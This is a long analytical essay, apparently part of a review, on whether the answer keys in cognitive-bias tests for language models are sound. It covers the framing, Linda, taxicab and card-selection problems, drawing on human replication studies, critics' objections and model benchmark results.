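A framing effect occurs when rewording the same options changes what people choose. Unlike ego depletion, it has survived large replications, so a model that shows it may well be doing what people do. But the answer key for a framing item depends on the two descriptions meaning the same thing, and critics of the human research have given two reasons to doubt that they do.

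### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two response programmes. One group of 152 people read descriptions of the outcomes in terms of lives saved, and another 155 read descriptions in terms of deaths.

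| Version | Programme | Outcome | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| Gains | B | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be | 28% |
| Losses | C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| Losses | D | 1/3 chance of no deaths, 2/3 chance of 600 deaths | 78% |

If exactly 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 die, so A is the same programme as C. B is likewise the same as D. The gamble saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people on average, as many as the sure option, so neither choice is wrong in itself. A cautious person can reasonably prefer the sure option, and a bolder person can reasonably prefer the gamble.

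The norm concerns the pair of answers. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman call it invariance, meaning that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. Someone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Each participant answered only one version, so the experiment didn't show any individual contradicting themselves. But two similar groups should have chosen the sure option about equally often, and the shares differed by 50 percentage points.

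### How large is the effect now?

The first Many Labs project, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the disease problem with the same numbers, but dropped the word "Asian" and named each participant's own country. It found an effect with a d of about 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original study. For a choice between two options, 0.60 corresponds to a gap of a little under 30 percentage points. The human effect is therefore real but roughly half as large as first reported, so the 50-point gap from 1981 is too large to use as a human baseline.

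In the autumn of 2020, when the pandemic had made the problem less far-fetched, Gaines (2025, *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*) asked 1,000 Americans to choose between two ways of loosening COVID restrictions in their state. The share who chose the sure option was only about 5 percentage points higher in the gains version than in the losses version, and the difference was not statistically significant. The data were about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

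This result was unusual. Gaines compared it with 11 other estimates from 2020, and most were at least as large as the Many Labs figure, though none matched the original. It made little difference whether the question was about COVID or an unnamed disease. One possible explanation for the small effect is that Gaines's version of the gains question referred to saving "200 of those 600 people", which makes it easier to see that the two options are equal on average. But the losses version had no such change, and its results were further from the original.

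Lists of successful replications can overstate the support for this particular problem. FORRT's replication database page *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* records four replications of the 1981 article, all successful. One is *Many Labs 2*, but Klein and colleagues used another of the article's problems, about whether shoppers would travel to another store to save the same sum on a cheap item or an expensive one. Another is a study of people's preferences for information they cannot use. These are framing effects too, but they provide little evidence about choices between a sure outcome and a gamble.

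### Does "200" mean exactly 200?

"200 people will be saved" can mean that exactly 200 people will survive or that at least 200 will. People often use numbers in the second way. Someone who says "I have £20" when a friend asks to borrow £20 may well have more. The disease problem leaves room for this reading because Programme A, the sure option, gives the fate of only 200 of the 600 people, while the gamble covers all 600 in both of its outcomes.

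Suppose a reader takes the stated number as a minimum and thinks every number from there up to 600 is equally likely. Programme A then saves between 200 and 600 people, or 400 on average. Under Programme C, between 400 and 600 people die, or 500 on average, so 100 are saved. The gambles do not change, because 600 is everybody and "nobody" can only mean zero.

| Programme | People saved on average, if the numbers are exact | People saved on average, if the numbers are minimums |
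|---|---|---|
| A (200 saved) | 200 | 400 |
| B (gamble, gains) | 200 | 200 |
| C (400 die) | 200 | 100 |
| D (gamble, losses) | 200 | 200 |

A reader who understands the problem this way and wants to save as many lives as possible should choose A in the first version and D in the second, which is the pattern Tversky and Kahneman counted as inconsistent.

The assumption that every number is equally likely is generous, but a much weaker one is enough. The options are tied when the numbers are exact. If a reader thinks there is even a 10 percent chance that Programme A will save 50 more people than stated, the expected number of lives it saves rises from 200 to 205, which breaks the tie for someone who cares only about that number.

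The psychologist David Mandel tested this explanation in three experiments published in 2014, using a similar problem about 600 people stranded in a war zone. In two of them, the framing effect was present when the numbers came with the words "at least" and disappeared when they came with "exactly". In the third, most people said they had understood the numbers as minimums, and the framing effect depended strongly on how each person had understood them.

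Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, however, reported that they still found the effect in their own studies when they included the word "exactly". In 2016, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin used instructions, worked examples and repeated quizzes to make sure that participants took "200 saved" to mean that the other 400 would die. Participants who understood this still showed a robust framing effect.

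A broader 2024 experiment by Michael DeKay and Shiyu Dou suggests that both sides are partly right. They wrote nine descriptions of the options as gains and nine as losses, then compared all 81 pairs. Some descriptions mentioned only the good outcomes, some only the bad ones, and some both. Which outcomes were mentioned explained much of the variation in people's preferences, but a considerable framing effect remained when the comparison was balanced.

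On present evidence, the "at least" reading probably contributes to the effect in the original problem but is not necessary for it. People who know the numbers are exact and still change their answer are breaking the norm.

That conclusion about people does not make the original wording a good test item. If an item doesn't rule out the "at least" reading, a switch could be an error or a sensible response to an ambiguous sentence, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. The original problem includes an instruction to assume that the figures are "the exact scientific estimate", which favours the exact reading, but an exact estimate can still turn out to be too low. Adding "exactly" to each number is an easy fix. Stating both outcomes, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 will die", also removes the ambiguity, but it removes the difference between the frames too, so the item can no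 longer test for a framing effect.

### What a choice of words reveals

The second challenge is that the two descriptions, though logically equivalent, do not carry the same information. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that a listener can learn something from a speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that somebody has drunk from it, even though "half full" describes the same amount of water.

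The argument fits evaluations of a single figure particularly well. A colleague who says that a supplier delivers 10 percent of its orders late may be hinting that this is worse than usual, while "90 percent on time" suggests that the colleague is satisfied. A manager who rates the supplier lower after the first description may be responding to the hint rather than to the word "late" itself.

How much lower the rating should be depends on how much a mention of lateness reveals about the supplier. Suppose that half of all suppliers are worse than average, and that people mention lateness for 60 percent of the worse ones and 40 percent of the better ones. By Bayes' rule, hearing about lateness raises the chance that this supplier is worse than average from 50 to 60 percent. That justifies a somewhat lower rating, but not a much lower one. These figures are invented, and what real speakers mention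 may reveal more or less. Without real figures, nobody can say how much of a shift in ratings is error.

The better reply to Sher and McKenzie is that the hint in a frame matters only if it tells the listener something new. If the manager already knows how often the supplier's rivals deliver late, the colleague's choice of words adds very little. In the disease problem, too, it is harder to see what the word "saved" could reveal, because the same speaker uses it for both programmes and the problem already gives the consequences of each. It is also true that the frame carries no information in an experiment, because the researcher assigns it at random, but this is a weaker reply because participants usually don't know it and bring habits from ordinary conversation.

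According to Gaines, Kahneman recalled that Tversky had found the same effect in public-health officials, who responded with "embarrassed silence" when they learned that their answers were inconsistent. Their silence suggests that they saw no good reason for their answers. But it is weak evidence against Sher and McKenzie, because people can pick up on a hint without being able to explain it afterwards.

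### GPT-4 does the sums and switches anyway

In March 2023, Talboy and Fuller gave the disease problem to ChatGPT, which was then based on GPT-3.5, and to Google's Bard (*Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, 2023). They repeated the test that August and added GPT-4, which brought the total to five pairs of answers. In four pairs, the model chose the sure option (A) in the gains version and the gamble (D) in the losses version, as most people do. In August, Bard chose the sure option both times.

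The prompts say "200 people will be saved", without "exactly", but GPT-4's explanations give some indication of how it read the numbers. In the gains version, it calculated that both programmes would save 200 people on average and chose A because its outcome was guaranteed. In the losses version, it calculated that both would lead to 400 deaths on average and chose D because it offered a chance that nobody would die. A model that read the numbers as minimums would not have found the programmes equal. A model's explanation is not a reliable record of what produced its choice, but these don't support the "at least" defence.

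ChatGPT's explanation for choosing D in March contained a plainer mistake. The explanation was that 400 certain deaths were worse than D's worst case of 600, which is false on any interpretation of the numbers.

In the blog post on cognitive biases mentioned earlier, even Thorstad, who defends models against several other charges of bias, accepts that these framing effects are real and undesirable. Thorstad argues that the programmes are the same in both versions, so there seems to be no good reason to favour a different one. If a health official asks a model which programme to adopt, the advice will depend on how the official phrases the question, and anybody who controls the phrasing can steer the advice.

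Thorstad is right that such a pattern would be undesirable, but Talboy and Fuller's evidence for it is weaker than Thorstad's concession suggests. They report one answer per version in each round of testing. A model that picked at random would go from A to D a quarter of the time, and would do so in at least four pairs out of five with a probability of 16 in 1,024, or about 1.6 percent. Pure chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the five pairs come from only three systems and are not independent. Bard's choice of D in March was also tentative, since the same answer included a statement that Bard might choose C if it had to decide at once.

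A single switch doesn't strictly violate invariance either. Someone indifferent between two options may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and GPT-4 had just calculated that the options were equal on average. To show that the frame affected the choice, a researcher would need to run each version many times and find that the model chose the sure option much more often in one than the other.

The two prompts also differ in more than their frames. As printed, the losses prompt leaves out the story about the disease. It begins "For a second group of subjects (Group 2)" and includes a note that everything else is the same, although the researchers reset the models between tests. A model that received only this text would not have been told that 600 people were expected to die without a programme. But the text would have revealed that it came from a psychology experiment, and every session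 had opened with an instruction to imagine being a human. Such cues can matter a good deal. In PsyAgentBench, gpt-oss-120B showed a large framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment.

### The wording of the benchmark items

The main benchmarks mostly avoid these faults, but they test different things and call them all framing. Malberg and colleagues ask the model to rate something like the supplier's delivery record, instead of using the disease problem. Their item involves no gamble, so a model's attitude to risk cannot affect the result.

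All 19 models whose framing scores are legible in the published results shifted their answers in the same direction as people do. GPT-4o scored 0.48 and Yi-Large 0.53. A model could score about 0.4 by rating a supplier 5 when the description says "90 percent on time" and 3 when it says "10 percent late". The smallest Llama model scored 0.10, but it also failed to choose an option in a third of all the benchmark's tests, so its low score is poor evidence of good judgment.

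The "at least" reading is also possible here, but it is a minor worry because a percentage taken from a company's records is hard to read as a minimum. Malberg and colleagues' description of the item does not require the word "exactly", so "90 percent on time" could mean "at least 90 percent on time", which sets a lower limit on the supplier's quality, while "at least 10 percent late" sets an upper one.

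Sher and McKenzie's challenge is more serious, because their argument best fits the kind of evaluation this item asks for. A model trained on human writing may have learned that people mention late deliveries when lateness is a problem. The answer key counts any drop in the rating as bias, even if the drop reflects that inference. Since the model is given the actual figure, a drop of two points on a seven-point scale seems too large for a hint to justify, but a hint might justify a drop of half a point. CogBias takes its judgment problems from this dataset, so the same caution applies to any framing items among them.

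Knipper and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by making one option better than the other. In their example of two surgeons, one has 11 percent mortality and the other has 83 percent success. The first surgeon's patients have an 89 percent survival rate, but that is the better record only if "success" means survival. If another 10 percent of those patients survive a failed operation, the first surgeon's success rate is 79 percent, which is lower than the second surgeon's. The item should give survival and death rates instead of success rates.

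Resistance to framing varied more than one might expect from the overall scores, ranging from 0.13 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 0.94 for o4-mini. Models trained to reason step by step did much better than others of the same size.

| Model size | Standard Qwen2.5 model | Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 14 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.83 |
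| 32 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.87 |

Whether a model was built for reasoning explained about 21 percent of the variation in framing scores and less than 4 percent for each of the other seven biases. This makes sense if the items resemble the surgeon example, because a model that does the subtraction will find the better option. Reasoning may not prevent the switch in the disease problem, where both options have the same expected number of survivors. GPT-4 did that arithmetic correctly in both versions and still chose differently.

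None of these three studies compared the usual wording with "exactly", so they don't show how much of any model's framing effect depends on reading numbers as minimums. A researcher could test this by running the disease problem several hundred times in each frame with the plain numbers, with "exactly" and with "at least". Separate runs could ask how many of the 600 people would die under Programme A. If the gap between the frames disappeared with "exactly", the original switch would look like a reasonable response to an unclear question. If the gap remained and the model also said that 400 people would die, the switch would be an error, even if people make it too. For the supplier item, the researcher could add the rivals' delivery records and say that a coin toss had decided the wording, so that the model could infer nothing from the word "late".

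## Which answer is right in the Linda, taxicab and card-selection problems?

Psychologists use probability theory or logic to determine the correct answer to each of the Linda, taxicab and card-selection problems, so a single answer can be marked wrong, whereas a framing problem takes two answers to show an inconsistency. Most people answer incorrectly by this standard. Critics reply that many of them gave a sensible answer to a slightly different question.

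### Linda the bank teller

In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman gave people a description of an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared about discrimination and social justice, and she joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the feminist bank teller.

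The norm is the conjunction rule, which says that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Suppose Linda has a 5 percent chance of being a bank teller, and 90 percent of bank tellers like her are feminists. The chance that she is both is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 percent. Whatever the figures, this chance can't exceed the chance that she is a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called the error of ranking "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller" the conjunction fallacy. They attributed it to representativeness, the habit of judging probability by resemblance, since Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical one.

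Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that most such "errors" don't violate probability theory. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, gave two reasons in Linda's case. First, some statisticians hold that probability theory applies only to repeated events, and Linda's job isn't one. Second, the words are ambiguous. "Probable" can mean "plausible", and the description makes the feminist bank teller the more plausible character. People may also read the options in two ways to which the conjunction rule doesn't apply. In several studies, 20 to 50 percent of people seemed to take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, and another 10 to 20 percent read the longer option as "if Linda is a bank teller, then she is a feminist".

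The word "and" can mean either the overlap of two groups or the two groups combined. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) point out in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* that someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is inviting both groups, not just the colleagues who are also friends. If "bank tellers and feminists" works the same way, it describes a larger group than "bank tellers" and should get the higher estimate.

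The objection about single events is less persuasive than the one about words. Suppose one lottery ticket pays if Linda is a bank teller, and another pays the same prize only if she is a feminist bank teller. Anyone who would pay more for the second ticket is overpaying, whatever statisticians think "probability" means, because it can never win unless the first one does.

### Kahneman and Tversky's reply

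Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer in 1996, partly with experiments that leave less room for other interpretations. In one from 1983, people chose a sequence of colors and won $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was RGRRR and another was GRGRRR. About two-thirds of people bet on GRGRRR, which looks more typical of a mostly green die. But GRGRRR is RGRRR with an extra G in front, so it can't appear unless RGRRR does.

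Gigerenzer replies that these violations of the conjunction rule also largely disappear when people judge frequencies instead. That shows how to help people see the rule, but it doesn't excuse those who placed the losing bet, because the bet contained no ambiguous "probable" or "and".

Tversky and Kahneman did use frequencies in another experiment. They asked how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" appear in about four pages of a novel, and how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Typical estimates were about 13 and 5, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Gigerenzer objects that the effect depends on asking the two questions separately, so possibly no one contradicted themselves. This is fair if the fallacy means holding two inconsistent beliefs at once. It is a weaker defence for a language model, because the same model can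 answer both questions in separate runs and give estimates that can't both be right.

In the studies that Gigerenzer cites, the share of people who break the rule in the Linda problem falls to 20 percent or less when the question asks for frequencies. This version describes a group of women like Linda and asks how many are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. The two sides later tested this together in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They found that frequency wording alone did not remove the effect, but that it disappeared when they also dropped the unrelated items from the list and used clearer phrases, such as "bank tellers who are feminists". Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about what the results meant.

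In another of the 1983 studies, the first option was that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement. This wording rules out reading the option to mean that she isn't a feminist, yet 57 percent of people still chose the conjunction. Some of the original 85 percent therefore seem to have misread the option, and many of the rest seem to have made a genuine error.

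The answer key is correct for an item that forces the mathematical reading, but the usual wording doesn't force it. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) asked models to rank "Linda is a bank clerk" alongside "Linda is a bank clerk and is active in the feminist movement". A model that takes the first to mean "only a bank clerk" can rank it below the second without breaking any rule of probability. Gigerenzer remarked in 1996 that no computer program had mastered the everyday skill of working out what a word like "probable" means in context. Language models are now good at this, so the skill can also mislead them. The lottery tickets would make a better item if the story is new, because Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* that models often solve famous puzzles but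 fail trivially easy versions of them.

### The witness and the taxicab

A cab causes a hit-and-run accident at night. In this city, 85 percent of cabs are Green and 15 percent are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests the witness in similar light and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80 percent of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Blue?

Many people say 80 percent. The textbook answer comes from Bayes' rule:

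P(Blue | witness says "Blue") = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

In the taxicab problem, the cab is more likely to be Green even though the witness said it was Blue. Green cabs are so much more common that the ones mistaken for Blue would outnumber the Blue cabs identified correctly. Psychologists count the answer that the cab is 80 percent likely to be Blue as base-rate neglect.

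The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on two assumptions that the story doesn't state. One is that Blue cabs make up the same share of the cabs that could have been in this accident as they do of all cabs in the city. If Blue cabs did half of the driving in that area at night, the answer would be 80 percent, the same answer people are criticised for giving.

The other assumption is that the witness makes errors at the same rates on the street as in the test. Gigerenzer contrasts Tversky and Kahneman's treatment with that of the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, who started with how witnesses behave. A witness who knows that Blue cabs are rare, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, will say "Blue" only when the cab looks very blue. Under a standard model of perception, a witness who was 80 percent accurate in a test with equal numbers of each colour would then say "Blue"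 for about 42 percent of Blue cabs and about 3 percent of Green cabs.

| Assumption | Probability that the cab was Blue |
|---|---|
| The city's mix applies, and the witness errs as in the test | 41% |
| Half of the cabs on the road were Blue, and the witness errs as in the test | 80% |
| The city's mix applies, and the witness says "Blue" more cautiously because Blue cabs are rare | 71% |

An item can remove both doubts by specifying that the cab is a random draw from all the city's cabs and that the error rates hold for cabs drawn this way. Without these details, 41 percent is still the answer to the intended problem, but an answer of 60 percent with an explanation does not necessarily show that the model neglected the base rate.

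Some benchmark items meet this standard. In one from Alsagheer and colleagues, depression is three times as common among single people as among married people, and 20 percent of the group is single. Of every 100 people, the 20 single ones count three times each, so their share of the cases is 60 / (60 + 80), and the printed answer of 43 percent is correct.

Another item in the same test has the wrong answer in its key. A study has 995 farmers and five doctors. One participant knows a great deal of medical terminology, wears a stethoscope and is "an expert in medicine". According to the key, this person is more likely to be a farmer. If the description fits four of the five doctors and one farmer in a thousand, it fits about one farmer in the study, so the person is about 80 percent likely to be a doctor. A model that answers "doctor" has used the base rate correctly, but the test scores it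 as biased.

An earlier test, *Comparing Rationality Between Large Language Models and Humans* (Karanjai, Alsagheer and colleagues, 2024), includes a question about whether Kurt, who works on Wall Street and wears Armani suits, lives in a condo or a farmhouse. He is one of 1,000 people, of whom three live in a condo and 997 in a farmhouse. His description would have to be about 330 times as common among the condo dwellers as among the farmhouse dwellers to make the condo more likely. It might be, since few people commute to Wall Street from a farmhouse. ChatGPT scored 50 percent on the base-rate items and people scored 56 percent, but those totals don't show how many of the answers marked wrong were reasonable.

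### Counting cases

Gigerenzer's best-known contribution to this dispute is making the cab problem easy by restating it in counts that psychologists call natural frequencies. Out of 100 such accidents, 15 involve a Blue cab, and the witness says "Blue" in 12 of them. The other 85 involve a Green cab, and the witness says "Blue" in 17 of them. So the cab is Blue in 12 of the 29 cases in which the witness says it is.

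According to Gigerenzer, natural frequencies roughly triple the share of people who reason as Bayes' rule requires, to about 50 percent in one set of studies and 75 percent in another. Percentages of each group don't help in the same way, because the solver still has to combine them with the base rate. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (Araya, 2025) describes a study of schoolchildren who could not solve such problems with probabilities. With natural frequencies, sixth-graders did as well as adults given probabilities.

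The correct answer is the same whether the problem uses percentages or counts, since 12 out of 29 is 41 percent. But the format affects the comparison with people, because a model can look much better than they do on problems stated in percentages and only slightly better on the same problems stated in counts. The effect of format also makes the human error look less like a fixed defect in reasoning.

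The format can affect models' answers too. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi used two versions of a problem about an HIV test, one with percentages and one with counts. In the version with counts, one person in 10,000 has the virus and tests positive, and one of the other 9,999 also tests positive, so a positive result means a 50 percent chance of infection. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2 all did better with counts, but the three Llama 2 models did not. Araya found that later reasoning models didn't use natural frequencies unless told to, and then only inconsistently. This is a drawback in a tutor, which was Araya's interest, but reaching the right answer by algebra is not an error.

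### Four cards and a rule

Peter Wason devised the card-selection problem in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

The answer is E and 7. Only a vowel with an odd number breaks the rule, so only those two cards can reveal a violation. The 4 is irrelevant because the rule allows any letter with an even number. Most people choose the E, often with the 4, and fewer than 10 percent choose the E and the 7.

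In 1994, Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that people treat the cards as evidence about a general pattern instead of looking for exceptions among the four. In their model, people testing the rule "if p, then q" compare the hypothesis that q always accompanies p with the hypothesis that p makes no difference to q. The best card to turn over is the one expected to remove the most uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

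Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, measured in bits. If the hypothesis of dependence has probability d, the entropy is

H = −d × log2(d) − (1 − d) × log2(1 − d)

which is 1 bit when the odds are even and 0 when the matter is settled. Take the rule "if people eat this mushroom, they get a rash". Suppose that 10 percent of people eat the mushroom, 20 percent get a rash, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely.

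If someone has eaten the mushroom (the p card), the chance of a rash is 100 percent under dependence and 20 percent under independence. The overall chance of a rash is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. A rash raises the probability of dependence to 5/6, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty, while no rash rules out dependence and leaves no uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65, or 0.39 bits, so turning this card reduces the initial 1 bit of uncertainty by an expected 0.61 bits.

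The same calculation for the other cards gives the middle column below. The last column uses figures closer to Wason's own cards, with vowels at 20 percent and even numbers at 50 percent.

| Card | Gain with P(p) = 0.1 and P(q) = 0.2 | Gain with P(p) = 0.2 and P(q) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| p (ate the mushroom, or a vowel) | 0.61 bits | 0.31 bits |
| q (has a rash, or an even number) | 0.15 bits | 0.03 bits |
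| not-q (no rash, or an odd number) | 0.05 bits | 0.11 bits |
| not-p (did not eat it, or a consonant) | 0.01 bits | 0.01 bits |

In the mushroom case, the best two cards are p and q, which people tend to choose. Asking people with a rash what they ate is more useful than questioning the far larger number without one.

But the result depends on p and q both being rare. With Wason's letters and numbers, the not-q card has about three times the expected information gain of the q card, so the best pair to choose is the same as under logic. Oaksford and Chater can reply that people are applying a habit that works for everyday rules, most of which concern uncommon things. That makes choosing the 4 understandable, but it is not the best choice for these cards.

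The wording of the question can also rule out their account. If the rule covers only these four cards, turning over the 7 can help settle whether it is true, but turning over the 4 can't. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi use a version that adds, in brackets, "which cards could violate the rule above?" This question asks for counterexamples, so a model that picks the 4 is wrong under any theory of evidence.

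A researcher studying how models gather evidence could drop the logical answer key. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compares people and models with an optimal agent in a game where players choose what evidence to collect. It measures separately how much players lose by collecting poor evidence and by drawing poor conclusions from the evidence they have. Longer reasoning mainly helped models draw better conclusions.

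### Thorstad's defence of the models

Arguments like Oaksford and Chater's were meant for people. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad argues that they apply at least as well to models because, under the definition described earlier, a bias in a model is whatever would be a bias in a person.

Thorstad's first case is Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model that Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues tested on several versions of the card problem in 2022. It chose the logically correct pair at most about half the time, and in many versions at most 20 percent of the time. It often turned the q card. These choices are roughly what Oaksford and Chater's account predicts, so Thorstad sees no more reason to call Chinchilla biased than to call people biased. He thinks the defence may be even stronger for models, because critics doubt that human brains can do the calculations that probabilistic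 accounts require, and computing power is less of an obstacle for a neural network.

Thorstad's second case concerns availability, the shortcut of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories, one for "no interaction" and four for kinds of interaction. About 85 percent of the training data belonged to the "no interaction" category. Lin and Ng then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and asked the model to classify the resulting text. Since this text named no drugs, they expected an unbiased model to choose each category 20 percent of the time, and counted any departure from 20 percent as availability bias.

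Thorstad objects that a good reasoner with no other information should rely on what is common. This seems right. A model that matched the training data exactly would choose "no interaction" about 85 percent of the time, and Lin and Ng would give it a bias score of 65 points. With all 25,296 training examples, GPT-3 scored 52, so it underused the base rate. The 20 percent standard is also arbitrary. If Lin and Ng had merged the four kinds of interaction into one category, the "unbiased" share would have risen to 50 percent without any change in the drugs.

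The results don't fit a well-calibrated reasoner perfectly, however. After 100 training examples the score was 78, so the model chose "no interaction" about 98 percent of the time, which is more than the base rate justifies. Lin and Ng's answer key was wrong, but correcting it leaves some error in the model. (Thorstad's third case, about anchoring in computer code, turns on similar questions of relevance.)

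Thorstad's argument extends a defence of people to models, but it doesn't show that the defence succeeds for people. Oaksford and Chater's account fails for people when the question asks for violations of the rule, so it fails for models in that case too. Thorstad also repeats a suggestion from Dasgupta and colleagues that an apparent bias is more likely to be rational if very different kinds of mind share it. A shared bias would be good evidence of this if the minds were independent, but language models learn from human writing.

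### If the prompt asks for logic

Thorstad partly anticipates the objection that a model told to apply logic should do so, whatever people do by default. Dasgupta and colleagues gave Chinchilla five rounds of extra training that rewarded logical answers, and its choices moved substantially towards the logical ones. Thorstad takes this to suggest that the model could learn the logical interpretation quickly and had not been using it before.

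The experiment also fits a simpler explanation, which is that the model was bad at the problem and improved because researchers rewarded it for right answers. And being able to learn a task doesn't excuse failing it beforehand, when the instructions were clear. A better test would leave the model unchanged and vary the prompt, asking in one version for the most informative cards and in another for every card that could break the rule. A model that understood both readings would choose different cards for each.

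Researchers could also vary how common p and q are. Thorstad notes that people's choices shift with such changes, which is part of the evidence for Oaksford and Chater's account. If a model still picked the q card when q was very common, it would not be maximising information, and the probabilistic defence would not cover it. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that the defence applies to models. It found that models, unlike people, tend to read "if" rigidly, either as "if and only if" or as a logician's truth table defines it, which would give them no reason to pick the q card.

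### Wrong, or wrong like a person?

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tried to assess a model's errors separately from its resemblance to people. In August and September 2023, they gave seven models 12 tasks, ten times each, including the Linda, hospital and card-selection problems. They recorded whether the final answer was correct, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether a wrong answer was the one people typically give.

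| Model | Correct, sound reasoning | Correct, faulty reasoning | Wrong as people are | Wrong in another way | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 11.7% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 0.8% |
| Bard | 35.8% | 23.3% | 8.3% | 32.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 4.2% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
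| Llama 2, 13 billion | 5.0% | 19.2% | 3.3% | 70.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2.5% | 19.2% | 16.7% | 60.8% | 0.8% |

Most of each model's wrong answers did not show the human bias. GPT-4 gave 23 wrong answers, and only five showed it. The other 18 contained bad arithmetic, faulty logic or a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. Many of the largest Llama model's responses were refusals, and one described the Linda problem as containing harmful gender stereotypes.

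These results are much stronger evidence that the models departed from a norm than that they resembled people. Huang and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as finding human-like rates of bias in GPT-4. The labels may have contributed to the confusion, because Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also count a correct, well-reasoned answer as "human-like". By that definition, GPT-4 gave human-like answers 73 percent of the time, mostly because it solved problems that people usually get wrong.

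In a postage version of the card problem, the task is to decide which letters a postal worker must turn over to check that all those going to the USA have a 90-cent stamp. People do much better on this than on the version with vowels and even numbers, but the models did not. Bard correctly explained that it had to turn over two of the letters, but then named only one as its answer.

### Newer models and the cards

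Later models do much better, and they are more accurate on rules about conduct than on abstract rules. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 160 card problems. Half had rules about what people must or must not do, such as "if it is sunny, then the guard is obliged to unlock the door". The other half had abstract rules about letters, numbers and symbols. An answer counted as correct only if it named both correct cards and no others. The table shows the results for six of the models when the prompt had no worked examples.

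| Model | Rules about conduct | Abstract rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |

The answer key for the rules about conduct is hard to dispute. Someone checking whether the guard has obeyed is looking for violations, so Oaksford and Chater's question about a general pattern doesn't arise. The three best models' near-perfect scores are therefore good evidence that they can do this kind of reasoning.

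The low scores on the abstract rules may partly reflect flaws in the items. Wason said that every card had a letter on one side and a number on the other. The example prompt that Abe and colleagues print does not give the equivalent information about its cards. One of their rules is that if a card does not show a musical note, the opposite side does not contain a word for a feeling. The cards show a note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast", and the answer key lists the percent sign and "Sad" as the cards to turn over. But "Fast" is not a musical note either, so under the rule its other side must not contain a word for a feeling. The model should therefore check that card as well, unless it assumes that words appear on only one side of each card.

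Both gpt-oss models did that, and the benchmark marked them wrong. The four reasoning models turned over the corresponding card in 45 to 60 percent of problems with abstract rules that, like this one, have two negatives. They did so in 10 percent or fewer of the problems where only the second part of the rule was negative and they had no such reason to turn it over. Abe and colleagues found the extra card hard to interpret and didn't test this explanation. One could test it by adding a sentence that says what is on each side of the cards and seeing how much of the gap between the two kinds of rule remains.

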